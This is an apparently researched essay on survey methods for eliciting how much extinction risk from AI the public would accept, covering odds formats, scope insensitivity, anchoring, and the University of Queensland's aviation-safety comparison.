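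A person who doesn't believe that AI will cure cancer may also answer zero, but he is then giving his tolerance for a risk with no benefit, so he hasn't answered the question. Someone else might confuse the risk he would accept with the risk he expects, and type zero because he thinks AI could never kill everyone. He may be quite relaxed about AI, but his answer looks the same as that of someone terrified of it.

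Finally, some people reject the question. Thomas Dietterich declined the AI Impacts survey, but a member of a paid survey panel may find it easier to type zero. The question itself can provoke this, because asking for the highest acceptable probability implies that there is one. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their survey, which never asked whether limits on AI risk were appropriate and so may have implied that they were. A "not sure" option would identify some of the people who reject the question. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how likely the human race was to end within a decade, 16% were unsure, and a question about what risk they would accept is surely harder.

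A few follow-up questions can separate most of these reasons. The wordings below are invented.

| Follow-up question for people who answer zero | What the answer can show |
|---|---|
| "Would you accept a chance of one in a billion?" | A yes means the zero was a very small number. |
| "If you were certain that AI would cure most cancers, would your answer change?" | A yes points to disbelief in the benefit. |
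| "Suppose AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but prevented a pandemic with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. Would you accept it?" | A yes suggests a considered limit for the original benefit. A no suggests a moral rule. |
| "Did you answer zero because AI could never kill everyone, or because no such risk is acceptable?" | The first answer means the person gave an estimate. |
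| "Do you think this question can be answered with a number?" | A no points to a refusal. |

The pandemic question follows from the argument on the forum. Someone who weighs lives against lives should accept AI in that case because it lowers the total risk, but someone who believes nobody may impose a risk of extinction will still refuse. People may also say no because the question confuses them or seems implausible, so a no is weaker evidence than a yes.

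Researchers should keep both the considered limits and the moral rules in the results, because both describe what a person would accept, even though the rules can't be traded against benefits. Refusals, and zeros that turn out to be estimates, are better treated as missing answers. People who doubt the benefit can answer again assuming it is certain, and researchers can report those answers separately.

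These decisions can change the headline figure. Suppose 20 of every 100 people in the invented poll said no only because they rejected the question. Leaving them out raises the share accepting 1 in a million from 50% to 62.5%, and the share accepting 1 in 10,000 from 35% to about 44%. The median rises from 1 in a million to about 20 in a million. A researcher who leaves people out should therefore publish the median both with and without them.

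## Getting usable answers about very small probabilities

Someone who says she would accept a 1% chance of human extinction in return for cancer cures may mean one chance in a hundred, or she may mean "hardly any" and have picked 1% because it is the smallest percentage people commonly use. If she means about one in a million, her answer is about 10,000 times too high.

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from risk estimates and from surveys about everyday dangers, but it applies to risk tolerance too, because respondents choose from the same numbers. The problem is probably worse for tolerance, because the risk people will accept tends to be smaller than the risk they expect. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the median estimate of doom was 15% and the median limit on acceptable risk was 1%.

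### What people mean by 1%

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked American adults how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a paid survey website, kept the 2,407 who passed its checks, and adjusted the results to match the US population. The median estimate was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero.

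Taken literally, these figures mean that half of American adults see at least a 15% chance of AI killing everyone by 2100. Yet in the same poll, 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Both answers can be sincere, because 2100 is far away, but together they make it doubtful that everyone who answered 15% meant roughly one chance in seven.

When Rethink Priorities offered words instead of numbers two months earlier, 66% of respondents chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI within ten years, and 46% chose it for 50 years. The longer period in the June question explains part of the difference, but some people may well call a 5% chance "not at all likely". Rethink Priorities warned that respondents may not understand what different probabilities imply, and that the wording and answer options could change the results a great deal.

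People's probability estimates are somewhat consistent. In *Public opinion about existential risk*, participants could type any percentage, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction rose with the time period, as it should, from 1% over 50 years to 5% over 100 years and 20% over 500 years. At a constant yearly risk, 1% over 50 years would become about 2% over 100 years and just under 10% over 500, so participants either expected the danger to grow or chose round numbers to mean "tiny", "small" and "considerable". For the 50-year question, 134 of 395 people typed zero.

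On a slider with 1% steps, a respondent who would accept a one-in-a-million risk must answer either 1%, which overstates her tolerance 10,000-fold, or zero, which looks like refusing any risk.

Educated people also use percentages loosely. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at around 15%. She seems to have used 15% to mean "low".

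Instructions can help a little. Before asking for forecasts, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, explained that 0% means an event will certainly never happen and that anything under 50% means it is more likely not to happen. This should discourage careless answers of 0%. But the instructions describe every number between 0% and 50% the same way, so they don't help respondents distinguish 1% from one in a million.

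### Odds in place of percentages

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the form of a question has a very large effect on people's answers. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the chances of various global disasters. The institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimates of the chance by 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both were between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

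The institute then surveyed the same group again using a different format. It first listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median risk estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, beside known events | Ratio |
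|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 2% to a third of the chance that a newborn will become president. The graduates probably hadn't changed their beliefs about AI that much between surveys.

The second survey asked for odds instead of percentages, added the list of rare events, and repeated a question participants had already answered. Some participants may have taken the list as a hint that their first answers were too high. To find out which change mattered, a researcher could randomly assign new participants to four groups, which would answer in percentages or odds, with or without the list.

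Part of the drop may come from the format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". If 0.1% feels tiny but "1 in 1,000" doesn't, a person who wants to express a tiny risk has to choose a smaller chance when answering in odds. That would lower answers given in odds, as the institute saw, but it seems unlikely to explain a 600,000-fold drop.

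The list of events probably did more, because it showed people how small a probability can be. Karger demonstrated this in the interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million, then changed her guess to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure is about one in 50,000. This is only one guess, and Karger said he didn't know whether such comparisons help on average, but it does show that they can raise an answer as well as lower it.

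But some people's answers depend on which events are on the list. When the institute removed the rarest events and asked the public again, several participants gave AI extinction the lowest probability left on the list. Karger thought these people might be very badly calibrated, or might only be trying to convey that the risk is very low.

Nobody can check whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the true risk of extinction from AI. Karger's approach is to test question formats on events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, and then use the most accurate format to ask about extinction. In early results from an experiment with a few hundred participants, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, some formats produced more accurate forecasts of rare events. This approach can't validate a stated risk tolerance, because there is no true value for how much risk a person ought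 to accept. Researchers can only test whether the answers are consistent.

The effect also makes it risky to compare a tolerance with an estimate. Suppose a polling company asks for estimates in percentages and gets a median of 2%, then asks for tolerances in odds beside rare events and gets 1 in 30 million. It could announce that people face 600,000 times the AI risk they would accept. But the college graduates' answers differed by about that much when they estimated the same risk in both formats. The company would have to ask both questions in the same format for the ratio to be meaningful.

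When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters. People with settled views or long practice in forecasting would probably change their answers less than the public did. If the AI experts' answers did drop a hundredfold, their median for extinction from AI would fall from 3% to about 1 in 3,000.

### When answers ignore the size of the risk

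Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the quantity in the question changes by a large factor. Economists who put a value on safety have worried about it for decades. They ask people how much they would pay for a small cut in their chance of dying, then divide the payment by the cut to get a value per death prevented. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* sets out this method. If people would pay $500 to lower their risk by 1 in 10,000, the value is $5 million. If they would also pay $500 to lower it by 1 in 100,000, the value becomes $50 million, even though they care about their lives just as much.

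Krupnick (2001) reports a survey on what people would pay to reduce their chance of dying over the next ten years. The implied value of preventing one death ranged from about 1.2 million to 3.8 million Canadian dollars, depending on the size of the reduction. It would have stayed about the same if people's answers had been proportional to the reduction.

*Estimating a constant WTP for a QALY*, a study of what people would pay for better health, defines two standards that researchers use to judge such answers. Answers show weak scope sensitivity if people would pay more for a larger improvement, and strong scope sensitivity if they would pay in proportion to its size, so that a small improvement made ten times larger is worth ten times as much. Answers to a survey about AI risk should show at least weak sensitivity. If people accept a 1 in 100 chance of extinction as readily as 1 in 10,000,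 they aren't responding to the probability.

In *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999), James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed earlier surveys and found that most were too poorly designed to show whether people responded to the size of a health risk. They also repeated a survey whose published results had looked plausible, and found that people's answers were seriously insensitive to the size of the risk. A survey can therefore produce a believable average from people who paid little attention to the probabilities.

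Visual aids seem to help people respond sensibly to small probabilities. In *Valuing Mortality-Risk Reduction*, Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay for a car safety feature, varying both the size of the risk cut and the visual aid. People who saw no visual aid didn't offer reliably more for the larger cut. Those who saw either an array of dots or a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the risk by the same factor, offered amounts roughly in proportion to the size of the cut. Dots are less practical for the risks at issue with AI, because showing a one-in-a-million risk at 2,500 dots to a page would take 400 pages.

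Comparisons also help, if there are enough of them. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told people how likely a serious accident was at a chemical plant and asked how safe the plant seemed. They concluded that people need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities, particularly comparison scenarios at various points on the probability scale. This supports using the institute's list of ten events rather than a single comparison, such as lightning.

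Specialists need this help too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to collect probabilities by having cancer doctors mark a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors felt uncomfortable because the line gave them little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat. Asking them to picture a hundred patients with a particular form of a rare cancer didn't work either, because they had never seen that many. AI researchers have no past human extinctions to draw on, so a line from 0 to 1 with few labels is a poor way to ask them for either an estimate of the risk or the level of risk they would accept.

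### Refusing one chance in a billion

People may refuse a tiny risk even when they understand how small it is. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2018) describes a 1998 experiment by the economist Olivier Chanel in which subjects imagined a pile of a billion identical pills, one of them deadly. About half said they would not take a pill at random in exchange for $220,000.

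Suppose someone values her life at *l* dollars, is offered a payment *r*, and faces a chance *p* of death. If she simply weighs gains against losses in proportion to their probability, she should take the pill whenever

r > p × l

Someone offered $220,000 to take a pill with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing her should refuse only if she values her life at more than $220 trillion. Economists usually put the value of a life between $1.7 million and $7 million. At $7 million, the pill's risk is equivalent to losing less than one cent.

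Blasco and Chichilnisky found that ordinary caution about risk could explain refusing a one-in-a-billion chance of death, although one of the formulas they tried implied absurd caution in other choices. A person who followed it would pay only about $110 for a coin toss that pays either $100 or $200. But some subjects said they would not take a pill however small the chance of death. Ordinary caution can't explain that, because as the number of pills grows, the chance of death approaches zero and the offer becomes nearly the same as a free $220,000.

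Their alternative is a formula in which the worst outcome has a fixed weight that doesn't shrink with its probability. A share λ of the decision depends on the usual weighing of probabilities, and the rest depends only on the worst case. In that case the subject dies and only the payment is left, so its value is *r*. As *p* approaches zero, the value of accepting approaches

λ × (l + r) + (1 − λ) × r = λl + r

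The person refuses at every probability if this is less than *l*, the value of declining the offer. For a life valued at $3 million, that happens when λ is below about 0.93, so anyone who gives the worst case more than about 7% of the weight will refuse, however large the pile.

The formula describes the refusals but doesn't explain where the fixed weight comes from. A survey about AI could still test one of its consequences. A person accepts when *r* exceeds (1 − λ) × *l*, so a larger benefit can change their mind even when better odds can't. If people who refuse every extinction risk for the sake of cancer cures think this way, some of them should accept a small risk when the survey adds an end to poverty, while people who follow a strict moral rule against gambling with lives should still refuse.

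The experiment is only rough evidence about AI. Blasco and Chichilnisky don't report how many people took part, and the money was imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by refusing it. The pill endangers only the person paid to take it, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to expect more refusals in a survey about extinction.

A related pattern is zero-risk bias, the preference for removing a small risk entirely over a larger reduction that leaves some risk. In *Attitudes toward Managing Hazardous Waste*, Jonathan Baron, Rajeev Gowda and Howard Kunreuther (1993) described two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two of the cleanup plans each prevented six cases across both sites. A third prevented only five, but it ended all the cases at the site causing four. Of the respondents, 42% ranked the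 third plan above at least one of the others.

Zero-risk bias would make reducing AI risk from one in a billion to zero seem like a bigger improvement than reducing it from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, even though the second reduction prevents far more expected deaths. A "no risk" option in a survey will therefore attract people who might have accepted a very small risk if they had thought about what they would give up to eliminate it. "Do not build it" is a more accurate label, since other dangers would remain without advanced AI. A researcher could test for the bias by giving each label to half the sample.

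### Anchors and earlier questions

Anchoring occurs when a number people have seen pulls their later answers toward it. In a survey about AI risk, anchors can come from the ends of a scale, an example in the instructions, an expert's estimate or a previous question. The percentage format may itself act as an anchor, because people are used to seeing percentages between 1 and 99 and seldom see 0.00001%.

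Few researchers have tested anchoring on questions about AI. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, in which some people chose the lowest probability on whichever list they saw. Coleman and colleagues' experiment on human extinction is also relevant, though not specifically about AI, because asking first about losing a city roughly halved the median answer.

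In another test, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI researchers about the timing of AI progress in two ways. Some gave the probability that a development would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Others gave the year by which it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The two forms are logically equivalent, yet they produced different answers on every forecasting question in the survey, and the paper averaged the results.

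A tolerance question can fix the benefit and ask for the highest acceptable risk or, equivalently, fix the risk and ask for the smallest benefit that would justify it. Someone who would accept a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 for a cure for cancer should require a benefit about as large as that cure to accept a risk of 1 in 10,000. Giving each half of a sample a different form would show whether the stated tolerance depends on the form. If it does, publishing both results is more informative than averaging them.

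Yes/no questions have a similar weakness. A 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction may seem modest to someone who has just rejected 1 in 10, but alarming to someone who has just accepted one in a billion. Randomizing the order of the questions lets researchers measure this influence and keeps it from pushing the whole sample in one direction, but doesn't remove it. Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll asked people whether they agreed with a statement about AI risk and whether they supported it, and randomized the order of both the questions and the answer options.

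### A procedure for asking

The evidence supports a four-part procedure. Researchers have tested several of the parts separately, but apparently nobody has yet combined them in a survey of acceptable AI risk.

An **odds ladder** is a list of probabilities in which each rung is ten times less likely than the one above, from 1 in 10 down to one in a billion. The scale is logarithmic, so one in a million and one in ten million are as far apart as 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. *The Improbability Scale*, a proposal for explaining rare events to the public, expresses each probability *p* as −log₁₀(*p*), which rises by one whenever the event becomes ten times less likely. The events below could mark points on such a ladder.

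| Event | Chance | Percentage | Scale value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling a seven with two dice | 1 in 6 | 17% | 0.8 |
| A person's birthday falling tomorrow | 1 in 365 | 0.3% | 2.6 |
| Being struck by lightning within a given year | 1 in 250,000 | 0.0004% | 5.4 |
| Drawing a royal flush in five cards | 1 in 650,000 | 0.00015% | 5.8 |
| A random newborn becoming US president | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001% | 7.0 |
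| A supernova near enough to affect life on Earth within a given year | 1 in 630 million | 0.00000016% | 8.8 |

The percentages become hard to read well before the bottom of the table. In the "1 in X" format, X grows as the risk shrinks, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing risks with different denominators. Each rung could also give the chance with a fixed denominator, such as "1,000 in a billion" beside "1 in a million". The ladder also needs an option below one in a billion, its lowest rung, so that people who want the smallest number available don't appear to have chosen that specific risk.

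A computer starts each respondent at one of four randomly chosen rungs on a ladder of probabilities, say 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million, and asks whether she would accept that chance of extinction for the stated benefit. If she accepts, she moves up to a riskier rung, and if she refuses, she moves down. She stops when her answer changes, which locates her tolerance to within a factor of ten. Earlier rungs can't have influenced the first answers, so the researcher can draw a tolerance curve from those alone and compare it with the curve from the final answers.

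Comparing answers from different starting points also measures anchoring. Suppose the people who start at 1 in 100 end with a median tolerance of 1 in 10,000, and those who start at one in a million end at 1 in 100,000. On the Improbability Scale, the starting points are 2 and 6, and the medians are 4 and 5. The medians differ by one step and the starting points by four, a ratio of 0.25. The ratio would be 0 if the starting point had no influence and 1 if it determined the answer. The researcher should report that the median lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, depending on where people start.

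A numeracy check tests how well respondents understand and use numbers, including probabilities. It can be two or three short questions, such as "Which is more likely, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000?" and "If a million people each faced a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, about how many would you expect to die?" (The answer is 100.) The first question isn't enough by itself, because half the people who guess will get it right. The check should come at the end of the survey, because its numbers could otherwise influence respondents' later estimates.

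Researchers should report results with and without the people who fail a numeracy test. Excluding them makes the numbers more reliable, but they would also die in an AI catastrophe, and a sample limited to people who are good at arithmetic doesn't represent the public. Even the Forecasting Research Institute's group of college graduates changed its estimates 600,000-fold.

To test whether people distinguish between very small probabilities, a researcher can ask one random half of a sample whether they would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, and ask the other half about a 1 in 10,000 chance with the same benefit. More people should accept the smaller risk. With 500 people in each half and about 30% accepting, a difference of less than six percentage points could easily be due to chance. Each person has to see only one of the probabilities, because someone who has just refused 1 in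 1,000 can see that 1 in 10,000 is smaller and may accept it merely to look consistent.

Suppose the two halves of a sample are offered extinction risks that differ tenfold, and 30% accept in one half and 31% in the other. The likely explanations are that respondents aren't taking in the probability, or that they hold firm views that a tenfold change doesn't affect, with some refusing any risk of extinction and others accepting any risk that sounds small. Offering a third group a 1 in 10 chance would help to separate these explanations. If about 30% accept that as well, most of them are probably ignoring the number, and the survey hasn't measured how much risk they would accept. If only 5% accept it, people do respond to large differences, and the researcher can report a rough tolerance.

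## Comparing AI with the safety of air travel

Researchers can avoid tiny probabilities by asking people whether AI should be as safe as something they already know. The University of Queensland's 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA) used air travel as the comparison. Of the 933 Australians who took part, 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel, who wrote about the results for the university, says forecasters put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above that standard and AI experts put it 30,000 times above.

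### The survey and its question

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) credits the figures to a technical report compiled on 26 November 2025. Noetel's article for general readers doesn't give the aviation question's wording or answer options, or explain how the university recruited people and weighted their answers. The university surveyed 1,141 adults through a commercial online panel for the first SARA survey in early 2024. It set quotas for gender, age and state, then used census data to adjust the results to the Australian population. If the 2025 survey followed the same design, its sample was reasonable for online polling. With 933 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 94% is only about 1.5 percentage points either way, so the missing question wording is a bigger concern.

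The word "expect" is ambiguous. A passenger can expect her train to be on time, because the company owes her that, and also expect it to be late. The 94% is a risk estimate if respondents were predicting how safe AI will be, but it is closer to a risk tolerance if they were saying how safe it ought to be. The second reading is more plausible, because only 23% of the same sample trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

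"Meet or exceed" also groups people who would accept aviation's safety record with people who want AI to be a thousand times safer. At best, the 94% gives an upper limit on the risk most respondents would tolerate, and that limit depends on what "as safe as flying" means for AI.

### Rebuilding the 4,000

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a flight at 1 in 30 million and aviation deaths at about 150 a year. The two figures agree if passengers take 4.5 billion flights a year (30 million times 150), which is roughly the world total. For AI, he cites forecasters with good records in prediction tournaments, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. He doesn't show how he got 4,000 and 30,000 from those percentages.

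The percentages match those from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and AI experts gave separate risk estimates for extinction and for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table below reconstructs the calculation from those forecasts by multiplying each probability by the number of deaths, adding the results, spreading the total over 75 years and dividing by 150.

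| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths, if extinction kills 8 billion | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Expected deaths, if a catastrophe kills 0.8 billion | 17.0 million | 96 million |
| Total expected deaths | 47.4 million | 336 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 633,000 | 4.5 million |
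| Multiple of 150 airline deaths | about 4,200 | about 29,900 |

Noetel hasn't confirmed that he used this calculation, but it fits his figures well. Simpler calculations don't, since the catastrophe forecasts alone would give about 1,500 and 8,500, and the extinction forecasts alone about 2,700 and 21,300. His article also compares AI to five Dreamliners crashing every day, or one every four hours, which is six a day. The table's 633,000 deaths a year come to about 1,730 a day, enough to fill five planes with 350 people each or six with 290, which is about the capacity of the larger Dreamliners.

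If the reconstruction is right, the calculation counts some deaths twice. Extinction is also a catastrophe, so the 2.13% for catastrophe already includes the 0.38% for extinction. Removing the overlap lowers the multiples to about 3,900 and 27,700. However, the calculation could also understate the deaths, because 0.8 billion is the smallest toll that counts as a catastrophe and a real one could kill many more people.

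Both corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the forecasts. College graduates' median estimate was 2% when they answered in percentages. By Noetel's apparent method, and counting extinction alone, that makes AI about 14,000 times as deadly as flying. Their median when answering in odds was 1 in 30 million, which implies 267 expected deaths by 2100, or fewer than four a year, and would make flying about 40 times as deadly as AI. Superforecasters' answers would presumably change less between formats, but any error in their estimates carries over to the multiple.

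Newer expert estimates can't simply replace the 2022 ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel et al., 2026) reports MIT's survey, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. The survey also counts large financial losses as catastrophes, so its probabilities don't translate into deaths.

### What counts as a flight?

The 1 in 30 million risk is for one person on one flight, whereas the forecasts cover everyone until 2100. Dividing expected yearly deaths from AI by yearly deaths from flying avoids this mismatch, but the result depends on how much people fly. On the superforecasters' figures, the average person has about a 1 in 12,600 chance per year of dying in an AI catastrophe, the same risk as taking 2,400 flights a year. Someone who flies ten times a year faces about 240 times as much risk from AI as from flying. The ratio reaches 4,200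 only for someone who flies as little as the average person worldwide, about once every two years.

Respondents who asked for aviation-level safety also didn't say what the AI equivalent of a flight would be. The table lists four possibilities, assuming a 75-year period. The last row also assumes that the risks from different systems are independent.

| How AI matches aviation | Highest acceptable chance of extinction by 2100 |
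|---|---|
| Developing AI counts as a single flight | 1 in 30 million |
| AI causes 150 expected deaths a year | about 1 in 710,000 |
| Each year of living with AI counts as a flight | 1 in 400,000 |
| Each new AI system counts as a flight, with 100 new systems a year | about 1 in 4,000 |

The strictest and loosest limits in the table differ by a factor of 7,500, more than the gap Noetel reports between the public's standard and the superforecasters' estimates. A respondent could have had any of the four limits in mind, or none of them. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% exceeds all four, though, and is about 15 times the loosest.

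### Steady losses and a single disaster

Airline deaths vary from year to year, but they happen often enough to count. The crash of an Air India Dreamliner in June 2025 killed 241 people on board, more than Noetel's figure for a typical year. For AI, the superforecasters estimate about a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens by 2100, and a small chance that one kills hundreds of millions or billions of people at once. The figure of 633,000 deaths a year is an average over those possibilities, and the toll in any actual year is unlikely to be close to it.

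Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths will find aviation's average death rate a good enough standard for AI. Most people probably care about more than that, since the potential for mass death makes a risk seem less tolerable. Investigators also learn from each crash how to prevent others, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. Someone who gives weight to either point would want a stricter standard for AI.

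The two risks also differ in consent. An airline passenger chooses to board and gets a journey in return, while an AI catastrophe would also kill people who never used AI or wanted it. Starr's factor of 1,000 for voluntary risks didn't hold up, so there is no reliable factor for adjusting the aviation standard to account for this. The difference is smaller than it first looks, though, because passengers can't control the plane, and many people can't easily avoid flying for work or to see their families.

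### Chatbots or advanced AI

The objections so far mostly imply that the aviation standard is too lax for an AI catastrophe. They assume that respondents were thinking of a catastrophe, but many may have pictured a chatbot. According to the Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), 48.6% of Australian adults have used generative AI, which produces text or images.

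Australians' worries about AI are often about everyday harms. The top concerns in *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Safe AI Campaign, were jobs, privacy and criminal misuse. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), people who explained their views in their own words mentioned lost thinking skills and AI's tendency to make things up. In SARA, the most common reason for not using AI was privacy, which 57% named.

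People who want chatbots to be as safe as planes may be thinking of harms like leaked medical records. The 4,000-fold gap compares their answer with a forecast of billions of deaths, which they may never have considered. The aviation standard also gives odd results for chatbots. If a billion people each used a chatbot once a day, and each use carried a 1 in 30 million risk of death, chatbots would kill about 12,000 people a year, 80 times as many as airlines do. Few people would call that as safe as flying, although the risk per use would be the same as the risk per flight.

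Some respondents surely had extinction in mind, since many Australians told Roy Morgan that AI poses a risk of it. Researchers could find out how many by asking half of a sample about "the AI tools people use today" and the other half about "future AI that can do every job better than people".

### Would anyone choose "less safe"?

Choosing "less safe than aviation" sounds callous, because it means saying that AI should be allowed to kill more people than planes do, while respondents give up nothing by asking for more safety. The question would be more informative if the same people also answered it about other technologies. Cars are an obvious choice, since Australians drive every day despite the risk. The World Health Organization puts road deaths at about 1.19 million a year, nearly 8,000 times Noetel's figure for aviation. By the same arithmetic, road traffic misses the aviation standard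 by more than AI does on the superforecasters' estimates.

If 90% of respondents also wanted cars to be as safe as planes, the 94% for AI would mostly reflect a general wish for safety. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents did want safer cars, which is some reason to expect this. But they wanted cars to be about eight times safer, far less than the improvement needed to match planes.

The answers to SARA's question about benefits suggest the same thing. If the half of the sample who didn't refuse a 1% catastrophic risk accepted it, at least 44% of respondents both accepted that risk and asked for aviation-level safety. A 1% chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would mean 8 million expected deaths, about 700 times as many as aviation would cause by 2100. These respondents may have changed their minds when the question mentioned a benefit, or they may never have connected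 "as safe as flying" with a probability.

Aviation is also a much stricter benchmark than some that specialists use. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". If the catastrophe killed a million people, a risk at that limit would mean about 20,000 expected deaths a year, or 130 times the airline toll. With the same forecasts, a researcher who picked that benchmark could report that AI was only slightly too dangerous, or not too dangerous at all.

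The 94% figure shows that very few Australians will say it is acceptable for AI to be less safe than flying, so a government would struggle to claim public backing for a looser standard. It doesn't show that the public's risk tolerance is 1 in 30 million, or any other number, because many respondents may have meant that AI should face the sort of oversight that airlines face, with inspections, investigations and licences. Noetel similarly notes that aviation, nuclear power and medicines each have their own regulations and that the public expects the same for AI. That argument doesn't rely on the 4,000-fold gap, which depends on forecasts and conversions that respondents never saw.

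A better version of the question would put a price on safety and give the comparison a number. For example:

> Air travel kills about 150 people a year worldwide, and road traffic kills about 1.2 million. Suppose companies could build AI that does every job better than people. Making it as safe as air travel would double the cost of everything it produces, while making it only as safe as road traffic would add no cost. Which would you choose?

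Researchers could vary the cost at random, as they would vary the probability in a yes/no question. If 94% still chose aviation-level safety when it doubled the cost, that would be much stronger evidence of what people want than answers to a question that mentions no cost.

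## Trading catastrophe risk against cures, wealth and delay

SARA, the survey behind the aviation comparison, also asked Australians to give something up. Noetel reports three trades.

| What respondents would get | What it would cost them | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk falls from 5% to 0.5% | Advanced AI arrives 10 years later | 80% in favour |
| Lower catastrophe risk (size of the cut not given) | Advanced AI arrives 50 years later | A majority in favour |
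| Climate change solved and lifespans 20 years longer | A 1% catastrophe risk | Half refuse |

His article paraphrases the questions and omits both the exact share for the 50-year delay and the number of deaths respondents were told to count as a catastrophe. Only the last row puts a bound on risk tolerance, which is below 1% for half the sample for that pair of benefits.

### The price of a year's delay

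In the 10-year question, a 10-year delay lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, or 0.45 points per year of delay. If a 50-year delay gave the same reduction, the rate would be 0.09 points per year, about one chance in 1,100.

The reduction may have differed between the two questions, but this would matter little. If the risk started at 5% in both, a delay could remove at most 5 points, so the 50-year rate can't exceed 0.1 points per year. A smaller reduction would put the rate below 0.09, which would mean that people are even more willing to wait.

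These rates are upper limits on what supporters demand, since someone who would wait 10 years for 4.5 points might also wait 10 years for two points. They also don't show that anyone prefers 50 years to 10. If both delays cut the risk equally, nobody should choose the longer one, so people who back it are presumably comparing it with no delay.

Delaying advanced AI would lead to more deaths from disease if the AI would have cured diseases. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die during a 10-year delay. If the catastrophe is extinction, a delay that cuts its probability by 4.5 percentage points prevents 360 million expected deaths. The delay then saves lives on balance unless AI would have prevented more than 60% of the deaths in those 10 years. If the catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the same cut prevents only 36 million expected deaths, and the threshold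 falls to 6%. For a 50-year delay, the thresholds are 12% for extinction and 1.2% for the smaller catastrophe.

This count treats all deaths alike. Counting years of life lost instead would make delay look somewhat better, because many of the people AI might save would be old and would gain fewer years than the average victim of a catastrophe would lose. But someone who expects AI to cure most diseases, and thinks a catastrophe would fall well short of extinction, has a decent case against even the 10-year delay. SARA's summary doesn't show whether the 20% who didn't support the delay reasoned this way.

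Support fell by less than 30 points when the delay rose from 10 to 50 years. Respondents may have considered the difference, or they may have shown scope insensitivity, treating both delays as a long time. A researcher could test this by asking different people about delays of 2, 10, 50 and 200 years for the same reduction in risk. If support barely changed, the answers would be weak evidence of how long people would really wait.

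### Risks and benefits asked about separately

Very few published experiments offer people a benefit in return for a stated extinction risk from AI. Most surveys ask about benefits and risks separately, and the answers are hard to combine.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people rated statements about AI in 10 years' time by how much they expected each one and how risky and beneficial it would be. The statement that AI "destroys humanity" got an average risk rating of 42%, compared with 67% for AI that supervises our private life and 68% for misuse by criminals. Benefit ratings could be negative, and the destruction of humanity averaged −29%, slightly better than AI that knows the respondent's secrets (−35%).

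Surely nobody thinks losing their secrets is worse than everyone dying, so people probably mixed up how bad an event would be with how likely it is. They expected criminal misuse and, on balance, didn't expect AI to destroy humanity. Whatever the reason, subtracting one rating from the other would not show how much risk anyone would accept for a given benefit.

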